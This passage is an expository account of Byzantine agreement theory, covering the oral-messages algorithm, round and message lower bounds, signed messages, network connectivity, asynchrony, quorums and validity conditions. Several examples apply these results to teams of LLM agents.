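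The same construction rules out every n from 3 to 3f, because three agents can always divide n simulated ones into groups of at most f. A release team of five that hoped to survive two traitors would split into groups of two, two and one. (Two agents are a trivial exception. If one of them is faulty, there is no other honest agent to disagree with.)

Settling for approximate agreement does not help either. Suppose three generals had a method that, despite one traitor, always got the loyal lieutenants to attack within 10 minutes of each other and within 10 minutes of the time ordered by a loyal commander. The commander could use it to send exact orders, with 1:00 standing for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". A lieutenant who gets 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who gets 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between asks the other lieutenant and copies that decision, or retreats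 if the other has not decided either.

If the commander is loyal, a loyal lieutenant always gets a clear time. If the commander is a traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and their times are at most 10 minutes apart, so one cannot have 1:10 while the other has 1:50. They always do the same thing. The approximate method would therefore solve the exact problem, which is impossible for three generals.

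### The oral-messages algorithm

One protocol that works whenever n ≥ 3f + 1 is enough to prove the other half of the theorem. Lamport and colleagues call theirs OM(m), for "oral messages". The number m sets how many times the lieutenants relay what they have heard, and a group runs OM(f) to tolerate f traitors.

In OM(0), the commander sends an order to every lieutenant, and each lieutenant obeys what it receives. If nothing arrives, it retreats. For m greater than 0, OM(m) has three steps:

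1. The commander sends an order to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant passes on the order it received (or "retreat" if none came) to the other lieutenants. To do so, it acts as the commander in OM(m − 1), with the original commander left out.
3. Each lieutenant now has n − 1 values, one directly from the commander and one by way of each of the other lieutenants. It obeys the majority, or retreats if there is no majority.

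With four generals and one traitor, the group runs OM(1). Each lieutenant receives a value from the commander, sends it to the other two lieutenants, and takes the majority of the three values it has received.

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor and tells the others that the order was to retreat.

| | Commander | Lieutenant 1's report | Lieutenant 2's report | Lieutenant 3's report | Decision |
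|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 1 | attack | – | attack | retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack | – | retreat | attack |

Both loyal lieutenants obey the commander no matter what Lieutenant 3 sends them, because each already has two matching values from loyal generals.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 but "retreat" to Lieutenant 3. All three lieutenants are loyal and report truthfully.

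| | Commander | Lieutenant 1's report | Lieutenant 2's report | Lieutenant 3's report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 1 | attack | – | attack | retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack | – | retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | retreat | attack | attack | – | attack |

All three attack, even though Lieutenant 3 had a direct order to retreat. Their decisions match because each receives the same three values, though by different routes. If the commander had sent three different orders, every lieutenant would have found no majority and retreated.

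The rows for Lieutenants 1 and 2 are the same in both tables, so Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 3 is lying. It could not identify the liar with three generals either, but with four it does not need to, because attacking is right in both cases.

OM(1) also stops the attack that defeated the minimum rule, in which three honest agents started with 1 and a faulty fourth sent 0 to A and 1 to B and C. When the faulty agent acts as commander, each honest agent receives one 0 and two 1s, so it records 1 for the faulty agent. Each also records 1 for both of its honest colleagues, because the faulty agent's reports about them are outvoted two to one. All three therefore have the list 1, 1, 1, 1 and decide 1. Waiting until the last round doesn't help the faulty agent, because by then it can supply only one of three reports.

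In the release team, a Byzantine E told A and B "deploy" and C and D "hold". Under OM(1), with "hold" as the default, each of the four honest agents has two reports of "deploy" and two of "hold", so it records E's vote as "hold". Their lists then have two votes for deploying (A and B) and three for holding (C, D and E), so all four agree to hold, though E may well have changed the outcome.

### Why the algorithm works for larger groups

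One round of reports is not enough against two traitors, even among seven generals. Suppose the commander and Lieutenant 6 are traitors. The commander sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3 and "retreat" to Lieutenants 4 and 5. Lieutenant 6 then tells Lieutenant 1 that it received "attack" and tells Lieutenant 2 that it received "retreat". Lieutenant 1 counts four to two for attacking and attacks, while Lieutenant 2 counts three to three and retreats.

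OM(2) prevents this by making the lieutenants check each report as well. Lieutenant 6 has to send its report through OM(1) among the six lieutenants. Only one of those six is a traitor, so OM(1) ensures that the five loyal ones record the same value for Lieutenant 6. They then have identical lists and reach the same decision.

The general proof extends this reasoning by induction on m, showing that OM(m) works if OM(m − 1) does. If the commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 of the lieutenants are. There are more than 3m − 1 lieutenants, which is more than 3(m − 1), so OM(m − 1) works among them. All loyal lieutenants therefore record the same value for each lieutenant and compute the same majority.

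If the commander is loyal, removing it leaves all m traitors among the lieutenants. With seven generals, two of the remaining six could be traitors, which is too many for full agreement. Lamport and colleagues handle this case with a lemma that proves a weaker property. If there are at most k traitors and more than 2k + m generals, OM(m) ensures that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander.

For m = 0, the lemma holds because the order arrives directly. For larger m, the commander sends the same order v to everyone, and each loyal lieutenant relays it using OM(m − 1). This step has one fewer general and one fewer level, so the lemma's condition still holds and every loyal lieutenant records v for every other loyal one. There are more than 2k lieutenants, so the loyal ones outnumber the traitors and the majority is v. Setting k = m gives the condition n > 3m, which is the same as n ≥ 3m +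 1.

### Rounds and messages

OM(f) takes f + 1 rounds, and no protocol can guarantee a faster finish. Lynch (2025) recalls in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* that she and Michael Fischer were reading a draft called "The Albanian Generals Problem" when they noticed that every algorithm in it used exactly f + 1 rounds. They looked for a faster one, then proved that none exists. Fischer and Lynch (1982) published the proof in *A lower bound for the time to assure interactive consistency*.

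Their method, now known as a chain argument, can be seen in the smallest case, with three agents, one possible fault and a single round. Even a crash fault is enough. Begin with a run in which all three agents hold 1 and nobody fails, so they decide 1. Then change the run one small step at a time:

1. A crashes before sending its message to B. C receives the same messages as before and still decides 1, so B must as well.
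2. A crashes before sending to C either. B sees no change from the previous run and still decides 1, so C must as well.
3. A starts with 0 instead of 1. It sends nothing, so neither B nor C can notice.
4. A's messages get through again, first to C and then to B. At each step, one of the two sees no change, so the decision stays at 1.

Now no agent fails and A holds 0, but the decision is still 1. Repeating the steps with B and then C gives a run where all three agents hold 0 and decide 1, which violates validity, so one round is too few. With a second round, B could tell C that A's message never came, so a second faulty agent would be needed to hide the change. Roughly, f faulty agents can hide the change for f rounds but not for f + 1.

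This bound applies to the worst case. According to a 2019 Decentralized Thoughts post about it, protocols that use randomness can finish in a constant number of rounds on average, however many faults they tolerate. Runs of f + 1 rounds are still possible but very unlikely.

OM's more serious drawback is the number of messages it requires. With seven generals and up to two traitors, the commander sends 6 messages. Each of the 6 lieutenants then reports to the 5 others, which adds 30. In the last round, each lieutenant passes on every report it received to the 4 lieutenants who have not yet handled it, which adds 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 and brings the total to 156. A message in that round has the form "Lieutenant 2 told me that the commander told it to attack". *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes the final step of such a protocol as untangling a "complex web of hearsay and second-hand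 lies".

| Traitors tolerated (f) | Generals (n) | Rounds | Messages for one order | Messages if every general sends a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 | 1,092 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 | 36,090 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 | 108,384 | 1,408,992 |

A general can combine all the reports it sends to the same recipient in the same round into one message. This reduces the number of messages, but the recipient still has to process every report.

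Later protocols need much less communication. Dolev and Strong found the first protocol whose message count grows polynomially, or no faster than a fixed power of the number of agents. *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication* (Dolev, Fischer and colleagues, 1982) then gave a protocol that takes 2f + 3 rounds and sends a total number of bits that grows in proportion to nf + f³ log f.

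Their agents count supporters instead of tracking who told what to whom. If f + 1 agents support a claim, at least one of them is honest, so an agent can safely add its own support. If 2f + 1 support it, at least f + 1 of them are honest, which is enough to persuade every other honest agent. A *quorum* is the number of matching votes a protocol requires before it acts. When n ≥ 3f + 1, the honest agents can form a quorum of 2f + 1 by themselves.

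Dolev and colleagues left open whether a polynomial protocol could use fewer rounds. *Fully Polynomial Byzantine Agreement for n-Greater-Than-3t Processors in t+1 Rounds* (Garay and Moses, 1998) presents a polynomial protocol that uses the minimum of f + 1 rounds and works for any n above 3f.

### A guarantee against the worst case

It is easy to read more into the one-third limit than the proofs support. Written out in full, the two halves are:

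- If n ≥ 3f + 1, there is a protocol with which the honest agents reach consensus whichever f agents are faulty and whatever those agents do.
- If n ≤ 3f (and n is at least 3), every protocol fails for some starting values, some choice of at most f faulty agents and some behaviour on their part.

*Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (Tseng and Vaidya, 2012) states the usual assumption that faulty agents may work together and that they know the protocol, the network's layout, every agent's internal state and the content of every message.

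A group with fewer than a third of its agents faulty can still fail if it uses the wrong protocol. The minimum rule fails with one faulty agent among four, and the release team's one-round majority vote fails with one among five. The theorem's guarantee holds only for groups that run a suitable protocol, so it does not cover LLM agents that simply talk until they seem to agree, however many there are. To get the guarantee, a developer could let each LLM agent choose its vote and have ordinary software exchange the votes using OM or one of its successors.

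A group can still succeed when a third or more of its agents are faulty. Suppose seven agents take a one-round majority vote, and three faulty agents always send the vote "hold" to everyone. All the agents count the same seven votes, so they cannot disagree. If the four honest agents all want to deploy, they win by four to three. The group succeeds with 43% of its agents faulty because the faulty agents never send different votes to different agents. Experiments in which LLM agents succeed beyond the one-third limit are therefore compatible with the theorem. The faulty agents may not have found a behaviour that would defeat the group, or the set-up may have prevented it.

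Dolev and colleagues point out that if more agents are faulty than a protocol allows for, the honest agents may fail to agree without any of them noticing. They add that the problem extends beyond their algorithm, because an honest agent generally cannot tell whether a sender gave out conflicting values or faulty agents invented the evidence against that sender.

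## How signatures, network links and timing change the limit

The one-third limit applies when agents send oral (unsigned) messages, are all directly linked and communicate in synchronous rounds. If agents can sign their messages, a group can tolerate more faulty members. Missing links and unpredictable delays can reduce the number it tolerates, and in the worst case a single crash can prevent agreement.

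### Signed messages

A digital signature is a code that only the signer can produce but anyone can check. It works if every agent knows every other agent's public key in advance. When E signs its vote, A can forward the signed vote to C, and C no longer has to trust A to report it accurately.

With signed orders, three generals can reach agreement despite one traitor. Suppose a traitorous commander signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2. When the lieutenants show each other their orders, both have proof that the commander signed two different ones, so both fall back on a default, such as retreat. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, a traitorous Lieutenant 2 cannot produce a signed "retreat", so Lieutenant 1 safely attacks.

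Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains how a traitorous commander can still defeat a careless version of this protocol. The commander sends nothing in the first round, then sends a signed "attack" to Lieutenant 1 alone in the second and last round. Lieutenant 1 attacks, but Lieutenant 2 has received nothing and retreats, because no round is left for the lieutenants to exchange messages.

*Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1983) gave the standard solution, in which an agent requires more signatures the later an order arrives. In round k, an agent accepts an order only if k different agents have signed it, starting with the commander. It then adds its own signature and sends the order to everyone else in the next round. After f + 1 rounds, an agent that has accepted exactly one order obeys it, and an agent that has accepted none or several uses the default.

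Suppose the commander and Lieutenant 3 are traitors in a group of four generals, so f = 2 and the protocol lasts three rounds. The commander signs "attack" and sends it only to Lieutenant 3. If Lieutenant 3 signs the order and passes it to Lieutenant 1 in round 2, it has two signatures and Lieutenant 1 accepts it. Lieutenant 1 then adds a third signature and sends the order to Lieutenant 2 in round 3, so both loyal lieutenants have it. If Lieutenant 3 instead waits until round 3, the order has only two signatures when it reaches Lieutenant 1, who rejects it.

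The same reasoning works for any f. If an honest agent accepts an order before the last round, it has time to pass it on. An order that arrives in the last round must carry f + 1 signatures, at least one of them from an honest agent that has already sent the order to everyone, so all honest agents end up with the same orders. They need to relay only the first two orders they accept, since two are enough to show that the commander is faulty. With seven agents, this limit caps the traffic at 84 messages, compared with 156 for OM(2), although each message may carry several signatures.

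The protocol works with any number of traitors, although agreement is trivial when fewer than two generals are honest. It is no faster than OM, because f + 1 rounds are necessary even with signatures, as Dolev and Strong (1982) proved in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*.

The protocol also depends heavily on timing. Decentralized Thoughts points out that an agent cannot prove to an outsider when it received a message. Someone who was offline during the protocol and reads the signed orders afterwards cannot tell which ones arrived too late to count. If half or more of the agents are faulty, that person has no safe way to learn the decision.

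### One sender or everyone's votes

Dolev and Strong's protocol solves *broadcast*, in which one agent sends a value to the rest. Signatures help less with consensus, in which every agent starts with its own input. Even with signatures, consensus requires a majority of the agents to be honest, so n ≥ 2f + 1.

To see why, suppose a protocol for four agents could tolerate two faulty ones. Agents A and B start with 1, C and D start with 0, and all four follow the protocol.

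- From A and B's point of view, C and D might be Byzantine agents that merely pretend to have started with 0. Validity then requires A and B to decide 1.
- From C and D's point of view, A and B might be the pretenders, so C and D must decide 0.

The four honest agents therefore disagree. Signatures cannot help, because nobody has forged or altered anything.

If a majority of the agents are honest, they can use broadcast to reach consensus, as with oral messages. Each agent broadcasts a vote and takes the majority of the shared list. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* describes f faults among 2f + 1 agents as the optimal tolerance for agreement with signatures in a synchronous network. The release team of five can therefore tolerate two Byzantine members instead of one.

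The difference can be easy to miss in the literature. Lindell, Lysyanskaya and Rabin, in *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement*, write that signatures allow secure protocols for any number of corrupted parties, but the task they describe is simulating a broadcast channel. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), also list synchronous consensus with signatures as possible for any number of faults, but they explain in a technical remark that the known algorithm relies on a separate sender who signs the agents' starting values. A Byzantine agent then cannot claim a different starting value, which removes the difficulty that A, B, C and D faced.

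A channel that prevents equivocation has much the same effect as signatures, and a one-round majority vote over it works whenever n ≥ 2f + 1. The simulator of Berdoz and colleagues has a channel of this kind, so the theoretical limit to compare its results with is closer to a half than a third. (Stricter versions of validity can require more honest agents.)

### Missing links

In a sparse network, some messages have to pass through other agents, any of which may be faulty. *The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) shows that, without signatures, a network can tolerate f faulty agents if and only if f is less than a third of the number of agents and less than half the network's *connectivity*, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. The second condition means that any two agents without a direct link must have at least 2f + 1 routes between them that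 share no intermediate agent.

Suppose 20 agents form two fully linked groups of nine, connected only through two go-betweens, U and W, who are linked to everyone. This network cannot guarantee consensus with even one Byzantine agent, although 20 agents would be enough to tolerate six by head count alone. Its connectivity is only 2, because removing U and W splits it. If U is faulty, it can tell the left-hand group that the right-hand group proposes to hold, while W truthfully reports a proposal to deploy. The left-hand group cannot tell which report is true, and U can deceive the right-hand group in the same way.

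In *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (1981), Dolev describes the faulty go-between as a "filter" that ensures the two sides always get different values. He adds that knowing the faulty one is either U or W would not help the others.

With a third go-between, the honest reports would outnumber the false one two to one. In general, the sender sends its message along 2f + 1 separate routes, and the recipient believes a value when f + 1 copies agree. At most f routes contain a faulty agent, so at least f + 1 true copies and at most f false ones arrive.

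A faulty relay might invent extra copies of a message with made-up routes. To guard against this, each honest agent that forwards a message adds the name of the neighbour it came from. Every invented copy then carries the name of the faulty relay or another faulty agent, so the recipient does not count these copies as independent. Dolev proved that the limit is the same even if agents have no map of the network and know only who its members are and who their own neighbours are.

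A line has connectivity 1 and a ring of four or more agents has connectivity 2, so neither can tolerate even one Byzantine agent. To tolerate f Byzantine agents, each agent needs at least 2f + 1 neighbours, because removing an agent's neighbours disconnects it from the rest of the network. A network with a few hubs and many agents with only one or two links therefore cannot tolerate any Byzantine agents, whatever its size.

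Dolev's conditions apply to two-way links. With one-way links, Tseng and Vaidya found networks that can reach consensus even though some agents cannot communicate reliably with each other. One such network has two fully linked groups of seven agents, with four one-way links from each group to the other. With two faulty agents, reliable communication between the groups would need five separate routes, but the network can still reach consensus.

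Signatures also reduce the number of separate routes required, to f + 1. A faulty relay can block a signed message but cannot change it, so the message gets through if at least one route consists entirely of honest agents.

### When messages can take any amount of time

In an *asynchronous* network, every message arrives eventually, but there is no limit on how long it may take. LLM agents can come close to this. From outside, an agent working through a long chain of reasoning looks the same as one whose process has crashed.

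Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in such a network if even one agent may crash. The result holds even if no agent lies, no message is lost, and only one agent ever has to decide.

In the proof, a hypothetical scheduler chooses the order in which messages arrive. A situation is *open* (Fischer and colleagues call it bivalent) if the group could still decide either 0 or 1, depending on that order. The scheduler tries to keep the situation open forever.

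In at least one starting situation, the five release agents' votes must leave the outcome open. Five votes of 0 lead to 0, and five votes of 1 lead to 1. If the votes always settled the outcome in advance, then changing them from 0 to 1 one at a time would flip the outcome at a single change, say in C's vote. But C might crash before sending anything. The other four would then see the same thing in both cases and decide the same value, so C's vote cannot have settled the outcome.

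The scheduler can also deliver any waiting message and still leave the situation open, if it first delivers the right selection of other messages. Suppose that were false for some message m to agent C. Delivering m would then always settle the outcome, sometimes as 0 and sometimes as 1. There would have to be a turning point, where delivering m immediately leads to 0 but delivering one other message, m′, before it leads to 1. There are two cases:

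- If m′ goes to a different agent, the order makes no difference, because neither recipient's step affects the other's. The same situation would lead to both 0 and 1, which is a contradiction.
- If m′ also goes to C, only C knows whether it has received m′. Let C fall silent. The others have to decide without it in case it has crashed, and they decide the same value whichever step C took. But one step was supposed to lead to 0 and the other to 1, which is again a contradiction.

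The scheduler now takes the agents in turn, delivers each one's oldest message and keeps the outcome open each time. In this endless run, every message arrives and no agent crashes. The group still fails to decide, only because the agents have to allow for a possible crash.

This theorem concerns guaranteed termination. A protocol can still ensure that honest agents never decide differently, and the delays that keep it running forever may be very unlikely in practice. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that always terminates if any crashes happen before it starts and a majority of agents are still working.

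### Coin flips and eventual timeliness

One workaround is to let the agents make random choices. *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983) presented a protocol that reaches a decision with probability 1 as long as a majority of agents keep running, even if an adversary who knows everything about the system controls the scheduling. In such protocols, agents vote repeatedly, and each waits for only n − f votes per round because the rest may never arrive. An agent that sees enough support for one value adopts it. Otherwise, it flips a coin to choose its next vote.

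The scheduler cannot predict the coins, so they eventually match. With five agents, the chance of a match is at least 1 in 16 in each round, so the chance of still being undecided after 100 rounds is below 0.2%. Large groups take far too long to decide with independent coins, because all the coins rarely match. For Byzantine faults, Fischer and colleagues cite a later protocol by Gabriel Bracha that tolerates up to (n − 1)/3 faulty agents, the same limit as in the synchronous case.

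Another option is to assume that the network eventually becomes reliable. Dwork and colleagues point out that if agents are treated as faulty whenever they miss a time limit, a limit that is too short could soon make all of them count as faulty. They studied *partial synchrony* instead. In one version, a limit on delays exists but nobody knows what it is. In the other, the limit is known but starts to hold only at some unknown moment, the *global stabilization time*. Before then, messages may arrive late or not at all.

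A protocol for this setting must always be safe, but it only has to terminate once the network settles down. Dwork and colleagues argue that these requirements go together. Any disagreement happens at some point in time, and the network could still settle down after that point. A protocol that is correct whenever the network eventually settles can therefore never allow a disagreement, even if the network never settles.

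The tradeoff is a lower tolerance for faults. Crashes alone now require n ≥ 2f + 1. If half the agents could crash, each half would have to be able to decide without the other, so a long delay between two working halves would lead to two separate decisions.

For Byzantine faults the limit is n ≥ 3f + 1 even with signatures. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, had a protocol that could survive one Byzantine agent:

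1. If A and B both start with 0 and hear nothing from C, they must eventually decide 0, because C may have crashed.
2. If B and C both start with 1 and hear nothing from A, they must eventually decide 1.
3. Now A starts with 0, C starts with 1 and B is Byzantine. Messages between A and C are very slow. B treats A as in the first case and C as in the second, so A decides 0 and C decides 1.

B signs only its own messages. Its contradictory signatures would expose it if A and C could compare them, but both decide before each other's messages arrive. Weakening validity barely helps. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues proved in *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) that with n ≤ 3f in this setting, consensus is solvable only if some fixed answer is acceptable whatever the agents propose.

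### Why quorums overlap

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, turned these ideas into a system fast enough for ordinary use. Their protocol, usually called PBFT, keeps several copies of a service consistent, and its safety does not depend on messages arriving on time. In their benchmark, a file system built on PBFT was only 3% slower than the standard one.

PBFT has n = 3f + 1 agents and acts on a value only when a quorum of 2f + 1 has voted for it. Two quorums together contain 4f + 2 votes, but there are only 3f + 1 agents to cast them. The number of agents that belong to both is therefore at least

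(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1.

At most f of these agents are faulty, so at least one is honest. An honest agent votes for at most one value in each vote, so two different values cannot both reach a quorum.

With four agents and one possible fault, a quorum is three. Suppose D is Byzantine and tells A and B that it votes "deploy" but tells C that it votes "hold". A, B and D can form a quorum for deploying. A quorum for holding would need C, D and one of A or B, but A and B have already voted to deploy. If A had voted to deploy but B had not, neither side might reach three, and the agents would have to try again, which would delay the decision without making it unsafe.

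If up to f of n agents are faulty, a quorum cannot be larger than n − f, because the faulty agents may never vote and the others must be able to proceed without them. Two quorums of that size share at least n − 2f agents. This overlap must be at least f + 1 to guarantee that it includes an honest agent, so n − 2f ≥ f + 1, which gives the limit n ≥ 3f + 1. With three agents and one fault, a quorum can be no larger than two, and two such quorums may share only the faulty agent.

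The release team has five agents, one more than the minimum for tolerating one fault, so a quorum of 2f + 1 = 3 would be too small. A, B and E could form one quorum and C, D and E another, sharing only the Byzantine E, which is how E split the team's majority vote. If the team requires four votes, any two quorums share at least three agents, and E can no longer split the vote.

### Settling for nearly equal values

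Sometimes agents only need to end up close together, as when they estimate a temperature or a delivery time. *Approximate agreement* requires honest agents to finish with values within a chosen distance of each other and inside the range of the honest starting values. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986) studied this problem in *Reaching approximate agreement in the presence of faults*. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) traces the trimming filter back to that 1986 work.

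Suppose A, B and C are honest and hold 10, 12 and 14. A fourth, lying agent sends 50 to A and B but 0 to C. Each honest agent sorts the four values it has, including its own, discards the highest and the lowest, since f = 1, and averages the rest.

| Agent | Values it has | Plain average | After trimming | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 12, 14, 50 | 21.5 | 12, 14 | 13 |
| B | 10, 12, 14, 50 | 21.5 | 12, 14 | 13 |
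| C | 0, 10, 12, 14 | 9 | 10, 12 | 11 |

Plain averaging would leave the honest agents' values 12.5 apart, up from 4 at the start. Trimming leaves them 2 apart and still between 10 and 14.

A more believable lie, such as 13, might survive the filter but can do little harm. If a false value survives, the agent must have discarded f values at least as high. Those f values and the survivor cannot all be false, so some honest value is at least as high as the survivor. The same argument applies at the low end, so every surviving value lies within the range of the honest values.

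In this group of four, each round at least halves the gap between the honest agents, whatever the liar sends. After five rounds the gap is at most 0.125. The liar may be able to keep the gap from ever reaching zero, so this is not consensus. Rounding to whole numbers would not guarantee consensus either, since agents at 11.49 and 11.51 would round to different numbers. Approximate agreement still needs n ≥ 3f + 1, as the example of the generals with a 10-minute margin showed.

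### Trimming in a sparse network

Connectivity is the wrong measure of whether a network has enough links when its agents trim, because these agents use only what their neighbours send them and do not relay messages along several routes.

In one example network, ten honest agents form two fully linked groups of five, and each agent has one more link, to its own partner in the other group. Five separate routes connect any two agents in different groups, so by Dolev's conditions the network could survive two Byzantine agents. Everyone in the left-hand group starts with 0, everyone in the right-hand group starts with 10, and each agent trims one value from each end. An agent on the left has five 0s, counting its own, and one 10, which it discards as the highest value. Each agent on the right likewise discards its only 0. The two groups therefore stay at 0 and 10 forever, although no agent is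 faulty.

LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a suitable measure in 2013, which Lee and colleagues restate. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate, non-empty groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The ten agents above are not 2-robust, because each has only one neighbour outside its own group of five.

Suppose each honest agent has at most F faulty neighbours and trims F values at each end. The network must then be at least (F + 1)-robust, since otherwise two groups could ignore each other as the left and right did. A (2F + 1)-robust network is always enough. Ignoring a neighbour's value amounts to removing a link, and Lee and colleagues cite a lemma that removing up to k incoming links per agent lowers robustness by at most k. Each agent trims at most 2F values, which leaves the network at least 1-robust, so some agent's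 influence can still reach all the others.

Robustness requires many links. Even a fully linked network of n agents is only about n/2-robust, because when it is split into two halves, each agent has only about n/2 neighbours outside its own half. Tseng and Vaidya also note that LeBlanc and colleagues assume a faulty agent sends the same value to all its neighbours, which rules out the liar who sent 50 to A and 0 to C. Lee and colleagues have adapted trimming and robustness to LLM agents, whose answers often cannot be sorted from low to high.

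### The limits side by side

The last column applies each limit to a team of five agents, all directly linked to one another except where the table specifies a ring.

| Assumptions | Fault | Requirement | Faulty agents a team of five can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous rounds | Crash | Any number | Any number |
| Synchronous rounds, no signatures | Byzantine | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 1 |
| Synchronous rounds, signatures, broadcast by one sender | Byzantine | Any number | Any number |
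| Synchronous rounds, signatures or a channel that prevents equivocation, consensus on everyone's inputs | Byzantine | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 2 |
| Synchronous rounds, no signatures, some links missing | Byzantine | n ≥ 3f + 1 and connectivity of at least 2f + 1 | 0 in a ring |
| Partial synchrony | Crash | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 2 |
| Partial synchrony, with or without signatures | Byzantine | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 1 |
| No limit on delays, deterministic protocol | Crash | Impossible for f ≥ 1 | 0 |
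| No limit on delays, random choices, decision with probability 1 | Crash | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 2 |
| No limit on delays, random choices, decision with probability 1 | Byzantine | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 1 |
| Synchronous rounds, approximate agreement | Byzantine | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 1 |
| Synchronous rounds, approximate agreement by trimming neighbours' values | Byzantine without equivocation, at most F faulty neighbours each | (F + 1)-robust at least; (2F + 1)-robust is enough | 1 |

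## What the agreed value must satisfy

The number of faulty agents a group can tolerate depends on which decisions count as acceptable. The validity requirement used so far applies only when all honest agents start with the same value. When their values differ, it allows any decision, even a value that only a faulty agent proposed. Some tests of LLM agents have a stricter requirement, while others allow any value the agents agree on.

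Researchers have defined many versions of validity. The main ones are:

- *No condition*: any common decision will do.
- *Weak validity*: if every agent is honest and all start with the same value, they decide that value.
- *Unanimity validity*: if all the honest agents start with the same value, they decide it, whatever the faulty agents do.
- *Honest-input validity*: the decision is a value that some honest agent started with.
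- *Range validity*: the decision lies between the lowest and the highest honest starting value.
- *External validity*: the decision passes a check that every agent can run.

(The names vary between papers. Civit and colleagues call unanimity "strong" validity, while Goren, Moses and Spiegelman (2020), in *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement*, call it "weak".)

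Suppose the release team must choose an hour of the day, from 0 to 23, and a script can check whether the hour falls in the maintenance window, from 0 to 5. The table shows which hours each condition allows.

| Condition | A to D honest, starting with 3, 4, 4, 6; E faulty | A to D honest, all starting with 4; E faulty | All five honest, all starting with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Any | Any |
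| Weak | Any | Any | 4 |
| Unanimity | Any | 4 | 4 |
| Honest input | 3, 4 or 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Range | 3 to 6 | 4 | 4 |
| External | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |

When agents choose between two values, unanimity and honest-input validity are the same condition. Either all honest agents start with the same value, which both conditions then require, or each value has at least one honest agent starting with it, and both conditions allow either. With more than two values, the conditions differ. Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues (2024), in *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement*, give the example of agents that must agree on a room's temperature. Because of small measurement errors, the honest readings rarely match exactly, so unanimity allows the group to adopt a temperature that a faulty agent made up.

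A group can even settle on a value that nobody proposed. Tseng and Vaidya describe a way to agree on a longer value by running a separate binary consensus on each bit. Suppose some honest agents start with 1 (01 in binary) and others with 2 (10 in binary). They differ on both bits, so each run may end in 1. If both do, the group agrees on 11, which is 3.

### Crossing out names

*All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for which conditions agents can meet in synchronous rounds. Suppose the honest agents already share a list of everyone's claimed starting values, as in the problem that Pease, Shostak and Lamport solved. The list doesn't show which agents are faulty, so a decision is safe only if it would still be acceptable whichever entries, up to f of them, were crossed out as false.

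If every possible list has a safe decision, the agents can compute it from the list by a fixed rule. If some list has none, no protocol can meet the condition, because the faulty agents can make up their starting values and otherwise follow the protocol, so the honest agents can't distinguish the run from a fault-free one. With signatures, having a safe decision for every list is enough to meet the condition. Without signatures, the agents also need n ≥ 3f + 1, unless some fixed answer is always acceptable.

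Weak validity is easy to satisfy. If anyone crosses out an entry, at least one agent is faulty, so the condition allows any agreed value. The agents can adopt the common value if all n entries match and use a default otherwise. With signatures, this works against any number of faulty agents. But Constantinescu and colleagues show that if the same protocol must also work in an asynchronous network, fewer than half of the agents can be faulty, even if the protocol only has to work there when no agent is faulty.

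Unanimity fails the test when half the agents may be faulty. In the earlier case of four agents with starting values 1, 1, 0 and 0, either matching pair could be faulty, which would make the other pair's value the only acceptable decision, so no value is acceptable in both cases.

A weaker condition may let the protocol tolerate more faulty agents, but it does not much reduce the number of messages they must exchange. Civit and colleagues proved that even weak validity can require honest agents to send a number of messages that grows with the square of f.

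### The honest-input limit

Under honest-input validity, a value on the list is safe if at least f + 1 agents claim it, because at least one of them must be honest. If f or fewer claim it, they may all be faulty. Every possible list must therefore contain a value that at least f + 1 agents claim.

Let m be the number of possible values. If n is at most m × f, the starting values may be spread so evenly that none has more than f claimants, and then no choice is safe. If n is larger, such a spread is impossible, because m values with at most f claimants each account for at most m × f agents. The limit is therefore

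n > m × f.

With two values and signatures, the new limit is the familiar n ≥ 2f + 1. Without signatures, the agents also need n ≥ 3f + 1, but the new limit already implies this for three or more values. So with three or more values, signatures do not raise the number of faults a group can tolerate.

Unpredictable delays make the limit stricter because the agents can wait for only n − f starting values, and f of those may be false. They therefore need n − f > m × f, or n > (m + 1) × f. For two possible values this gives n > 3f, the usual limit for such networks.

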